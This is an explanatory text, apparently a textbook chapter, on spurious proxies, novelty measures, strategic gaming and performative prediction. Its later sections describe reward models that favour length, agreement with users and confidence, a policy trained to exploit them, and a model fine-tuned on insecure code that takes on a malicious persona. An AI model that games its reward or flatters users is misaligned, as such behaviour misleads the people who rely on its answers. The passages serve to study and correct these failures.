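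A negative score means that the conditions at a location are absent from the training data. Users sometimes misread it as meaning that the species couldn't live there. For example, *Projected distribution patterns of Alpinia officinarum in China under future climate scenarios*, a study of a medicinal plant, takes negative scores to indicate conditions beyond what the species can adapt to.

The score also depends heavily on the most extreme training values. If one training site out of 1,000 had a temperature of 30 °C, perhaps because of a faulty thermometer, the score at 24 °C would rise from −27 to 0.2. *Niche Conservatism Shapes Invasion Patterns of Opuntia Species*, a study of prickly pears, reduces this problem by discarding the top and bottom 0.5% of each variable's reference values.

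Elith and her co-authors tried the measure on the cane toad, which has been spreading across Australia since 1935. They fitted 24 models, using four algorithms and several ways of preparing the data. Every model had to extrapolate, and more so under a much hotter future climate. The models' predictions of where toads could live were mostly similar for the current climate but varied widely for the hotter one.

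Accuracy on held-out records from the current climate did not show which models to trust in a hotter one. Elith and colleagues compared each model's map with one from a physiological model based on the temperatures and ponds that toads need. The model with the lowest held-out score, 0.79 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, matched the physiological model most closely for the hotter climate, with a correlation of 0.78. A model that scored 0.95 matched it least closely, with a correlation of 0.27. The comparison is rough because the held-out tests differed in difficulty and the physiological model could be wrong.

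### Familiar values in new combinations

Because MESS checks each feature separately, it cannot detect a change in how features vary together. Elith and colleagues warn that this matters most when several indirect predictors jointly stand in for an unmeasured cause. *Here be dragons* (Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber, 2014) presents ExDet, short for "extrapolation detection", which measures both novelty in single features and changes in how they vary together.

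For values outside the training range, it uses

NT1 = Σ min(0, p − min, max − p)/(max − min), summed over the features

A temperature of 24 °C contributes −0.27 to NT1, which is the MESS score divided by 100. But NT1 adds up the features' contributions, while MESS keeps only the lowest, according to the manual for *r.exdet*, a version of the tool for the free mapping software GRASS. If rainfall is also outside its range by the same proportion, NT1 falls to −0.53 and MESS stays at −27.

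If every value is within its range, NT1 is zero, and the analyst turns to a second quantity:

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

NT2 = D² at the new site / largest D² in the training data

Here x is the list of feature values at the new site, m is the list of training averages, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a site is from the training average and gives more weight to differences in directions where the training data vary little. An NT2 above 1 means that D is larger for the new site than for any training site, so its combination of feature values is new.

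Suppose temperature averages 12.5 °C with a standard deviation of 3, rainfall averages 800 mm with a standard deviation of 200, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. Two sites are both at 17 °C, but the wet one gets 1,100 mm of rain and the dry one gets 500 mm. Each value is 1.5 standard deviations from its average. If both features are normally distributed, MESS gives the two sites the same score, about 13. But D² is 2.5 for the wet site and 22.5 for the dry one. If the largest D² in the training data is 10, NT2 is 0.25 for the wet site and 2.25 for the dry one, which marks the dry site as new.

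ExDet also identifies the most influential feature. When a site is unfamiliar because it combines feature values in a new way, this is the feature whose removal reduces the Mahalanobis distance most. An analyst can use the result to check whether a suspected proxy is the reason a site looks unfamiliar.

Mahalanobis distance works best when the training data form a single oval cloud. Suppose half the training sites are close to 5 °C, half are close to 20 °C, and the average is 12.5 °C. A new site at 12.5 °C is unlike any of them, but its D² is zero because it is at the average. MESS also gives it the maximum similarity score of 100, because half of the training values are below it.

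### The area of applicability

Meyer and Pebesma avoid this problem by measuring the distance to the nearest training site instead of the average. Their dissimilarity index takes four steps:

1. Standardise each feature by subtracting its training average and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each feature by its importance, w, which is how much the model's error rises when someone shuffles that feature's values among the sites.
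3. Find the distance from the new site k to the nearest training site i.
4. Divide by d̄, the average distance between all pairs of training sites.

In symbols, with a and b standing for any two sites and j for a feature,

d(a, b) = √Σ wⱼ²(aⱼ − bⱼ)²

DI(k) = min d(k, i) / d̄

In one example, the new site is 2.46 from the nearest training site and training sites are 2.29 apart on average, so the index, which is the ratio of the two, is 1.07. An index above 1 means the new site differs more from its nearest training site than training sites differ from each other on average.

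The weights keep the index from rising much when a feature that the model barely uses shifts. In one simulation, the correlation between the index and the model's true error was 0.71 with the weights and 0.62 without them.

The cut-off comes from cross-validation, which holds out one part of the training data, called a fold, at a time. Meyer and Pebesma calculate the index for every training site, using the nearest site in a different fold, and set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of these values. New sites below the cut-off make up the area of applicability. The area excludes more distant sites because cross-validation measures prediction error only across the shorter distances between folds.

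The 95% cut-off comes from 972 simulations of Europe, in which the outcome was a known function of six climate variables. Random forests were trained on 25 to 100 sites with 19 climate variables. With this cut-off, the true error inside the area differed from the cross-validated error by only 0.002 on average, partly because the cut-off was chosen to make the two errors match. It is recommended with reservations, since the simulations all had a similar design.

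The area of applicability can separate places where the cross-validated error is accurate from places where it is far too low. In one simulation with 50 training sites and an outcome that ranged from 0 to 1, the cross-validated root mean squared error was 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it.

Replacing a feature with its logarithm can greatly change the index's distances, even though it leaves a random forest's predictions almost unchanged. A single isolated training site can also make its surroundings look familiar, so later versions of the software report how many training sites are nearby.

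The method does not require a map. Meyer and Pebesma note that chemists use a similar idea, the domain of applicability, for models that predict the properties of molecules. For photographs, distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of similarity, but an analyst could measure distances within a neural network's internal representation, as Janet and colleagues proposed in 2019. However, the representation reflects what the network has learned to use. If a network relies on grass and ignores the animal, the distance between a cow and an unfamiliar animal on the same pasture will be small.

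### Why random splits flatter a proxy

The area of applicability is only as reliable as the cross-validation used to define it. Ordinary cross-validation assigns sites to folds at random, so a model can score well by using any feature that identifies a site's neighbourhood.

Suppose crop yields vary between valleys for unrecorded reasons and between fields in the same valley, each with variance 1. Longitude doesn't affect yield, but it shows which valley a field is in. A model that uses longitude predicts the average yield of the nearest training fields, and a model without it predicts the overall average. With many valleys and many fields in each, the mean squared errors are as follows.

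| Test | With longitude | Without longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out random fields | 1 | 2 |
| Hold out whole valleys | 3 | 2 |

When the test holds out random fields, the model can use longitude to infer the valley's average, which removes half of the error. If the test holds out a whole valley instead, the nearest training fields are in the next valley, whose average is unrelated. The error then has three sources: the field's difference from its valley's average, that average itself, and the average of the next valley, which the model used in its place.

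Blocked cross-validation holds out whole groups of data, such as areas of land, hospitals or years. The analyst can also create environmental blocks by grouping sites with similar feature values. Holding out one of these blocks forces the model to extrapolate.

The right test depends on where the model will be used. A farmer filling gaps in a survey of the same valleys should use longitude, and the random test gives the right error for that purpose, but a farmer in a new valley should not use longitude. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, argue that a test should reproduce the conditions in which the model will make its predictions. They point out that testing on spatial blocks can mislead when the training sites are spread randomly or evenly across the map, because few predictions are then far from a training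 site.

Their software chooses the folds for which the distances from held-out sites to their nearest training site best match the distances from places on the map to theirs. They demonstrated it with a random forest that predicts the number of plant species at sites in South America from climate and elevation. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the model explains.

| Features | Random folds | Distance-matched folds |
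|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 5 selected | 0.71 | 0.52 |

Both models scored 0.71 with random folds, which gave no reason to drop any features. With distance-matched folds, the smaller model did better. The software selects that model's features by starting with the best pair and repeatedly adding the feature that lowers the error most, until no remaining feature lowers it. The score of 0.52 is probably a little too high, because the same folds were used to select the features and to test them.

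Meyer and colleagues suggest that a large gap between the two kinds of test may indicate "clever Hans" predictors, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended signals.

The choice of folds also changes the area of applicability. Meyer and Pebesma simulated 500 training sites in 50 tight clusters. The cross-validated error was 0.021 with random folds and 0.039 when they held out whole clusters. Both estimates were close to the true errors inside the corresponding areas, which were 0.024 and 0.043. But the area for the random folds was much smaller, because it included only places very similar to a training site. An error estimate from a random split may therefore be accurate only for a small part of the map.

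Blocked cross-validation can reproduce only the differences between the blocks. If all the training hospitals use the same laboratory, it gives no protection against a new one, and neither does anchor regression.

### How well novelty predicts failure

Qiao and colleagues tested the effect of novelty with 16 virtual species. They defined each species to live wherever three summary measures of climate fell inside a sphere. They divided Eurasia into six regions, trained 11 algorithms on one region at a time and tested them on the other five. They scored each model by adding the share of presences and the share of absences it predicted correctly, then subtracting 1, so a model with no skill scores 0.

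All 11 algorithms did well where conditions overlapped with the training data, and their scores fell as conditions became more novel. Where values lay outside the training range, six algorithms scored close to zero, while the other five still did better than guessing.

The algorithms made different errors. BIOCLIM treats all conditions outside the range of the training data as unsuitable, so it missed the species there but had few false alarms. Maxent generally found the most presences under new conditions but also had the most false alarms. A novelty score shows where a model is extrapolating, but whether the model is more likely to miss the species or predict it falsely depends on the algorithm.

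A virtual species has the same requirements everywhere, so novelty caused the whole decline. Real species are a harder test, because competitors, soils and fires may also differ between regions. *A Test of Species Distribution Model Transferability Across Environmental and Geographic Space* (Charney, Record and colleagues, 2021) modelled 108 tree species using 286,551 forest plots in the western United States. The study divided each species' range into quarters, trained 11 kinds of model on one quarter and tested them on the opposite one.

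Within the training quarter, every kind of model averaged above 0.7 at ranking occupied plots above unoccupied ones, where guessing scores 0.5. In the opposite quarter, many models did worse than guessing. The share that beat guessing was 79% for generalised linear models (a relative of logistic regression), 46% for a simple climate envelope, and between 59% and 72% for the other nine kinds. The models usually failed by predicting that a species with a small range would occur almost everywhere. Charney and colleagues remark that a conservation manager might do better by circling areas on a paper map than by using a model with these odds.

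The models' ranking scores and plain accuracy both declined as the climate became less like that of the training quarter, but only the ranking scores clearly declined with geographic distance. Climatic distance was therefore the more consistent predictor of poorer performance, though a weak one. With more than 15,000 scores in the analysis, even a slight trend would be statistically significant. The reported test statistic of 18.84 suggests that climatic distance explained about 1% or less of the variation in the ranking scores.

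Charney and colleagues might have predicted failure more accurately with a better distance measure. They calculated the distance to the average of the training plots rather than to the nearest one, and gave all 19 climate variables equal weight. But no measure based on climate could have detected a difference in soil or competitors.

### Changes that novelty measures miss

When a model relies on a proxy, the main limitation of MESS, ExDet and the dissimilarity index is that they use only the features. A proxy can fail because its link to the outcome has changed, and these measures can miss that change.

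In the aspirin example, the model uses two yes-or-no features, aspirin and chest pain. All four combinations occur at the training hospital, so every new patient has an exact match in the training data and a dissimilarity index of zero. The index is still zero for every patient at the hospital that withholds aspirin from likely smokers, even though the ordinary model's error rises there from 0.071 to 0.103.

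Importance weights can also hide a change. Suppose a plant model includes both elevation and temperature but relies almost entirely on elevation, with importance weights of 1 for elevation and 0.05 for temperature. In a mountain range closer to the pole, a hillside has the same elevation as a training site but is three standard deviations colder. The distance between them would be 3 with equal weights but is 0.15 with the importance weights. Because the model relies on elevation as a proxy for temperature, the distance barely reflects the change in temperature that makes the proxy fail. Meyer and Pebesma mention that experts could set the weights instead, which would help here if the experts gave temperature enough weight.

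The measures can also flag patients for whom the link still holds. In the blood-test example, suppose that patients at a new hospital have had exposures ten standard deviations above the training average, and that the laboratory is unchanged. All three measures would flag nearly every patient. But if the relationships remain linear at such high exposures, the all-features predictor has the same error as before, 0.5. Flagging these patients is still reasonable, because the training data can't show whether the relationships remain linear that far above the average.

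Suppose instead that exposures are ordinary but the new laboratory's readings are too high by 3. The error of the all-features predictor rises to 2.75, compared with 1.00 if the analyst removes the test. If the variables are normally distributed, the largest D² among 1,000 training patients is typically about 14, while the new patients average 6.5. Fewer than one in ten would have an NT2 above 1, so most of the new patients resemble the training patients even though the shift does serious harm.

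Comparing whole groups of patients would reveal this shift, because the average gap between the blood test and the exposure rises from 0 to 3. But a change in the average doesn't always show whether the proxy has failed, since richer soil and a good year for weeds can produce the same feature data.

Outcomes from the new setting can show whether a model does better with or without a spurious feature, and sometimes very few are needed. If the laboratory's readings are too high by 3, about 20 patients whose true severity is known would usually be enough to show that the predictor does better without the blood test.

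## When using a proxy changes it

In most of the examples so far, proxies failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the model. People didn't surface roads to fool mayflies, and the new laboratory's blood tests would read too high whether or not a model used them. But a proxy that was reliable while researchers only observed it can also fail because a decision starts to depend on it. When a bank starts to lend based on how people use their phones, for example, people have a reason to use their phones differently.

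### Applicants who respond

Strategic classification is the study of predictions about people who alter their features to obtain a better decision. The institution moves first by choosing a model f, and each person then responds. In the version that Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) use in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, a person with features x makes the change a that maximises

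f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where c is the cost of the change. People therefore change a feature when the better score is worth more to them than the effort.

Suppose a lender wants to know how reliable a borrower is (Y), and uses how regularly the person tops up their phone credit (X). Topping up doesn't make anyone reliable, so X is a spurious feature. Assume, to keep the arithmetic short, that X and Y are equal until the lender starts to use X, with mean 0 and variance 1. The lender's score is wX. A borrower who raises X by b gains wb and pays b²/(2mg), where m is how easy the feature is to change and g is the borrower's own knack for changing it. The best choice is b = mwg, so the lender now sees

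X = Y + mwg

This is a model from Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. Let g have variance 1 and be unrelated to reliability. The average boost does no lasting harm, because the lender can subtract it from everyone's score. The differences between borrowers do the harm, and the mean squared error is

(1 − w)² + m²w⁴

With m = 1 and full reliance (w = 1), the correlation between X and Y falls from 1 to 0.71 and the error rises from 0 to 1, which is no better than ignoring the feature. If the lender retrains on the new data, the weight drops to 0.5. Borrowers then put in less effort, the correlation recovers to 0.89, and the next retraining raises the weight to 0.8. The weight eventually settles at 0.68.

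The error there is 0.32, but a weight of 0.59 would reduce it to 0.29. Retraining doesn't lead to this lower weight because it fits the model to the current amount of gaming, which the lower weight would reduce. Frankel and Kartik prove a general result in their model, that the lender should commit to using the feature less than the latest data seem to justify.

| Ease of change, m | Error at full reliance | Weight that retraining leaves unchanged (error) | Best weight (error) | Error with the feature removed |
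|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 (0.15) | 0.77 (0.14) | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 (0.32) | 0.59 (0.29) | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.42 (0.46) | 1.00 |

In this example, as with the blood test, some positive weight is always better than removing the feature. A lower weight limits the damage from a shift of a given size in both cases, but here it also makes the shift smaller. A selection diagram would have a square on X, but the size of the change it marks depends on the model.

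### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) treats strategic classification as one case of a wider problem. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what happens. For instance, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of the data when that model is in use. If Z is one example and ℓ is the loss, the model's performative risk is

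PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model θ\* is a stable point if

θ\* minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over all θ, with Z drawn from D(θ\*)

Retraining a stable model on the data that results from its use returns the same model. This sense of "stable" differs from the one that applies to features, since the model could still fail at another bank. A stable point also need not have the lowest performative risk, as the lender's weights of 0.68 and 0.59 show.

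When predictions are self-fulfilling, the best model can rely on a feature more than the stable one does. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which X is +1 or −1, the model predicts a probability of 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), while the best value is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33. Exaggerated predictions have a lower error because they push the outcomes closer to certainty. A bank could reduce its error in the same way by charging doubtful borrowers so much that more of them default. A low error therefore doesn't show that a performative model does any good.

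Retraining doesn't always reach a stable point. If the feature in the lending example is easier to change, with m = 3, its weight eventually alternates between 0.87 and 0.13. When the weight is high, borrowers game the feature, so the next model gives it little weight. Borrowers then stop gaming it, and the feature looks reliable again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if changes in the model shift the data little enough relative to how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each round also deploys a flawed model, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out that deployment often costs far more than collecting data.

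### Telling gaming from improvement

People who change their behavior in response to a model are not always gaming it. Miller and colleagues imagine a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants notice and contribute more. If contributing makes people better programmers, the company gets better applicants and its predictions stay accurate. If good programmers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions raise applicants' scores without improving their programming. Data from before the company used the feature are consistent with both explanations.

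Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a classifier f brings about as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

"Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise" calls people's response to a classifier improvement if it raises the average value of the outcome being predicted, and gaming otherwise. The paper proves that anyone who can reliably design classifiers that lead to improvement must already have solved a causal inference problem.

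The proof starts with a hypothetical procedure that finds such a classifier whenever one exists. Suppose an arrow of unknown direction joins two variables, the second is treated as the outcome, and the costs are set so that people can directly change only the first. If the procedure finds a classifier, then changing the first variable must affect the second, so the arrow points from the first to the second. If it finds none, the arrow points the other way. Repeating this for each joined pair would reveal the direction of every arrow in the diagram, which observational data cannot do in general. The proof assumes that people can always improve an effect by changing its cause, which holds in many but not all causal models.

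A classifier can use only non-causal features and still lead people to improve the outcome, so checking for such features can give the wrong answer. In one example, X causes Y, Y causes Z, and the classifier uses only Z. If raising X and Z together is easier than raising Z alone, people raise X as well, which improves the outcome Y. An exam can work this way. The score is an effect of knowledge, but where cheating is hard, studying is the easiest way to raise it.

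People's responses can supply some of the missing causal knowledge. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) proposes that a decision-maker observe which changes in features lead to changes in outcomes. The company would learn whether contributing improves programmers, though it might hire some poor ones while finding out.

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) notes that the argument for predicting from causes alone still holds when people respond to the model, because their responses don't change the mechanism that produces the outcome. Predicting from causes alone also still loses predictive information in this setting, according to research described in *Strategic Feature Selection* (2026).

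### Goodhart's law and the price of a signal

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) worked out how large the effect should be in a linear model. Suppose everyone can change a feature by an amount a at a cost of ca²/2, and its coefficient in the model is β. Everyone then changes it by β/c, which raises every prediction by β²/c, so doubling the coefficient quadruples the bias. Ridge regression penalises large coefficients, so it reduces gaming as a side effect.

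A statistician who knows how much effort or money manipulation takes can remove the bias completely by subtracting β²/c from every prediction. If that amount depends on the percentage change, the statistician can lower the coefficient instead. Either correction makes the predictions as good as before, but people still spend effort or money on manipulation that gains them nothing.

This correction works because gaming the feature is equally hard for everyone. When it is easier for some than for others, the feature measures a mixture of reliability and skill at gaming, and no constant can correct for that. But differences in difficulty can also make a feature more informative. In the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, able people find a signal easier to produce, so they produce more of it, and the signal indicates ability even though anyone could send it.

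Cover letters seem to have helped employers predict who would complete a job until software could write them. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Before language models came into wide use, an application one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring took effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Once language models were widely used, tailoring no longer predicted completion. The paper also estimated an economic model of the market. With the signal removed, employers in that model hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

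*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies how employers responded when the same platform gave some workers a one-click writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters had used it. The proxy failed because the tool made tailoring much easier. Employers shifted towards workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. These scores are harder to fake, but relying on them may shut out newcomers.

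*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya that measured how hard it is to change the behavior a model relies on. An app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them to change particular habits. Outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones, texts easier than calls, and the average length of calls easier than its variability. The researchers then offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings to people whom the app classified as, for example, high earners. When participants learned how the decision rule worked, standard models lost 23% of their predictive performance on average, while models that accounted for how hard each behavior was to change lost about 8%.

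### Reward models

Developers commonly train language models with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score new answers. Further training then adjusts the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that score higher. Length, formatting and agreement with the user can all predict which answer people prefer without making it more correct. Like the loan applicants, the training process can raise a score by changing such features, and it can very easily make an answer longer or more confident.

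*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a standard ranking. An older model favoured long answers to school mathematics problems. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to prevent this, penalised long answers so heavily that they preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one dropped by an average of 22.6%. On questions they could otherwise answer, the models preferred answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Their scores also correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models.

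A reward model with such biases may still rank most answers correctly, but problems start when another model is trained to maximise its score. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which the reward model's score kept rising with more optimisation, while the score from a second, fixed reward model, which stood in for human judges, peaked and then fell.

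*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that how this happens depends more on the largest errors than on the typical ones. Suppose answer quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A reward model scores a random 0.1% of answers 10 points too high and the rest exactly right. The system generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

| Answers to choose from | Average true quality of the chosen answer |
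|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 |

With 100 answers, the highest score usually belongs to a good answer, but with 3,000 it almost always belongs to one of the errors. If the errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, choosing from more answers would keep helping.

### Correcting the reward

The obvious remedy for a preference for length is to penalise length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this while training a small language model. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens (pieces of words). But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 80% to 84%. Without the penalty, neither changed during training. Expressions of doubt make answers longer, and reward models already score them lower,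 so penalising length can reward overconfidence.

Several methods use causal ideas to make the correction more precise. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) sorts them into those that weaken the influence of spurious features and those that strengthen the influence of causal ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) does both by adding artificial training pairs. Some pairs differ mainly in one attribute that makes an answer better, such as accuracy. Others place two answers to one question under an unrelated question and are labeled as ties, because neither answer addresses it. The reward model learns from the ties to ignore other differences between the answers.

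*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the reward model's internal representation into causal and non-causal parts. The average reward on mathematics problems then hardly varied with answer length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. Fein and colleagues compare a reward model's internal activity on wordy and concise versions of the same correct answer, and remove the direction in which the two differ. This reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 in the older model. It also slightly raised average accuracy, from 62.1% to 62.8%, when the five reward models each picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems. The technique failed for agreement, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong had side effects, such as reducing agreement with users who were right.

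*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a reward model that gives length a weight of w, so padding an answer by ΔL earns wΔL of undeserved reward. These methods aim to bring w close to zero, as the causal correction does in the simulation. But the simulation assumes that length has no effect on what people prefer. In real answers, some of the extra length is useful explanation, and a reward that is the same at every length may no longer give credit for it.

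Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the bias to another feature or goes too far. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer, because training on the corrected reward changes the answers the policy produces. The tester has to train policies with and without the correction, or at least select answers with each version of the reward, and then compare the answers' length, confidence and agreement as well as their quality. None of 30 published works on such corrections reported all the evidence needed to show that its method worked.

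Newer benchmarks make the fixed tests harder. *BiasReducer* (2026) assembled pairs of answers in which people preferred the shorter one, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. These pairs test whether a reward model can pick the preferred answer when length is misleading. They exclude cases in which people preferred the longer answer, so they can't show how often that happens.

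### Attackers

Loan applicants want to raise their own scores, and a training process only optimizes for a higher number. An attacker may instead want the model to fail, and needs only one practical way to cause that. An attacker who knows which correlation the model relies on can deliberately break that correlation.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of safety when attackers can adapt to the model. Suppose a bank's filter examines 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. It relies on a shortcut, catches 90 of the frauds and raises 50 false alarms, so its accuracy is 99.4%. The fraudsters then learn about the shortcut and alter that one feature. The filter now misses all 100 frauds, but its accuracy is still 98.5%. A better measure is the highest error rate an attacker could cause with the resources available, which ordinary test data can't show because they include no attempts to exploit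 the model.

Many companies respond by keeping their models secret and retraining them often. Björkegren and colleagues warn that secrecy leaves a system exposed if the rule leaks, and that it isn't an option where the law requires companies to explain decisions. Retraining also comes too late if the harm takes years to show up.

### Who can change the feature, at what cost and why

Before using a proxy to make decisions, an analyst should therefore ask who or what can change it. The answer should include people other than the subject of the decision, such as a company that sells help with applications, and any automated process that searches for high scores. If nobody with a stake in the prediction can change the proxy, as may be the case for the scenery behind a wild animal or the temperature of a hillside, the earlier tests are sufficient.

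The next consideration is how much effort or money it takes to change the proxy, compared with the benefit of changing it. Differences between people matter as much as the average. A proxy can remain useful if it is easy to change only for the people the decision-maker wants to select, but it becomes misleading if it is easy for people who are good at gaming the system. The difficulty also changes over time, as it did for cover letters, so a proxy that passes this test may need to be tested again when a new tool appears. Checking claims makes it harder to succeed with false ones, so guidance on proxy means tests, which use household characteristics to decide who is poor enough for a benefit, recommends variables that officials can verify as well as ones that predict poverty.

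People's incentive to change a feature depends on the stakes and on how much weight the model gives it, and the decision-maker partly controls both. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which a census added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people underreported owning one by 16%, apparently to seem poorer. A question about televisions that predicts poverty well in a survey with no effect on anyone's income may therefore predict it badly on an application for benefits.

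## What removing a shortcut costs

When people can game a feature, or a new hospital may break its link to the outcome, the obvious response is to remove it. In one situation this is clearly right. Suppose that in deployment the feature carries no information about the outcome beyond what the core features, meaning the reliable ones, already provide. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, prove that relying on the feature can then only add error. Let z be all the inputs, c the core features, h(z) the prediction, and h̄(c) the average prediction among deployment cases with the same core features. Then

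E[(h(z) − y)²] = E[(h̄(c) − y)²] + E[(h(z) − h̄(c))²]

The first term on the right is the error that remains after averaging out the spurious feature. The second is how much the predictions vary with that feature, and it can't be negative. The third term from expanding the square is zero here because, among cases with the same core features, this variation is unrelated to the outcome.

In the blood-test example, suppose the new hospital's laboratory mixes up its samples and gives each patient someone else's result. The all-features predictor then has an error of 2.00, of which 0.75 is the second term. Averaging out the test reduces the error to 1.25, and retraining on exposure alone reduces it to 1.00. Retraining does better because the old predictor gave exposure only half the weight it needs when the test isn't used.

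Tanaka and his co-authors study models that predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, so stretching the scale of the solutions' scores doesn't affect how they search. A model with all 59 features explained 85% of the variation on ordinary test problems but only 23% on stretched ones. A model with features computed from ranks explained 66% on both. Removing the scale information is therefore a large improvement if deployment includes stretched problems, but otherwise it lowers the explained variation by 19 points with no benefit in return.

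### Methods of removal

If the shortcut has its own column in a table, an analyst can drop the column and retrain. Images and text have no such columns, so engineers change the training data or the network instead:

- Balancing discards or reweights examples until the shortcut no longer predicts the label, for instance until cows and camels appear on grass equally often.
- Group-robust training sorts the examples into groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst.
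- Last-layer retraining freezes most of the network and refits only its final layer, usually on balanced data.
- Adversarial training penalises the network whenever a second network can recover the shortcut from its internal representation.
- Erasure finds a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the shortcut and deletes it.

Retraining only the last layer takes little compute, but it can't recover core features that earlier layers have already lost. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that shallow layers account for most of the encoding of spurious features, and deep layers for most of the forgetting of core features.

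Erasure can delete too much. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, consider a language model fine-tuned on deliberately insecure code. The model learns a malicious persona along with the coding task and gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Deleting the persona's direction reduces the harm, but the original model may also have used that direction for legitimate tasks. They argue for removing the new correlation and leaving the direction in place.

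The method fine-tunes the model once, finds the strongest direction in the resulting weight changes, discards that model, and fine-tunes again while blocking changes along that direction. On the insecure-code task, this removed all of the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance. The method assumes that the shortcut contributes more to the weight changes than any coherent part of the task does. There is always a strongest direction, whether or not it reflects a shortcut, so someone has to inspect it and decide whether it is spurious.

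### Losing accuracy, unequally

When the core features are noisy, a shortcut can supply information they lack, and removing it loses that information. Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removal can raise error even when the core features completely determine the outcome. This happens when there are fewer training examples than features. Many rules then fit the data perfectly, and training tends to pick the one with the smallest weights.

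Suppose the outcome is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the smallest-weight rule that fits this example is 2z₁, which ignores z₂. With s, it is z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. Here α is in effect a guess at the coefficient of z₂, since z₂ never varied in training. The true coefficient is 2, so removing s makes the rule less accurate whenever α is between 0 and 4.

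The guess can help some groups and hurt others. For example, a third core feature, z₃, might also have a true coefficient of 2 and be zero in training. If s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, the rule with s becomes 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, which has the correct coefficient for z₂ but is further off on z₃ than a rule that ignores z₃. Removing s then raises the error for people who differ mainly in z₂ and lowers it for people who differ mainly in z₃. Khani and Liang also prove that even if the training and test data are both balanced so that s and y are unrelated, removing s may help or hurt, depending on the core features.

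In one experiment, two models used 1,000 labelled examples to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing lipstick. One model received the photograph and a separate entry recording whether the person wore earrings, and the other received only the photograph.

| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with the earrings entry | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
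| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

The average fell by only one point, but individual groups changed by between 3 and 26 points, some up and some down, so the average alone understates the effect of removal.

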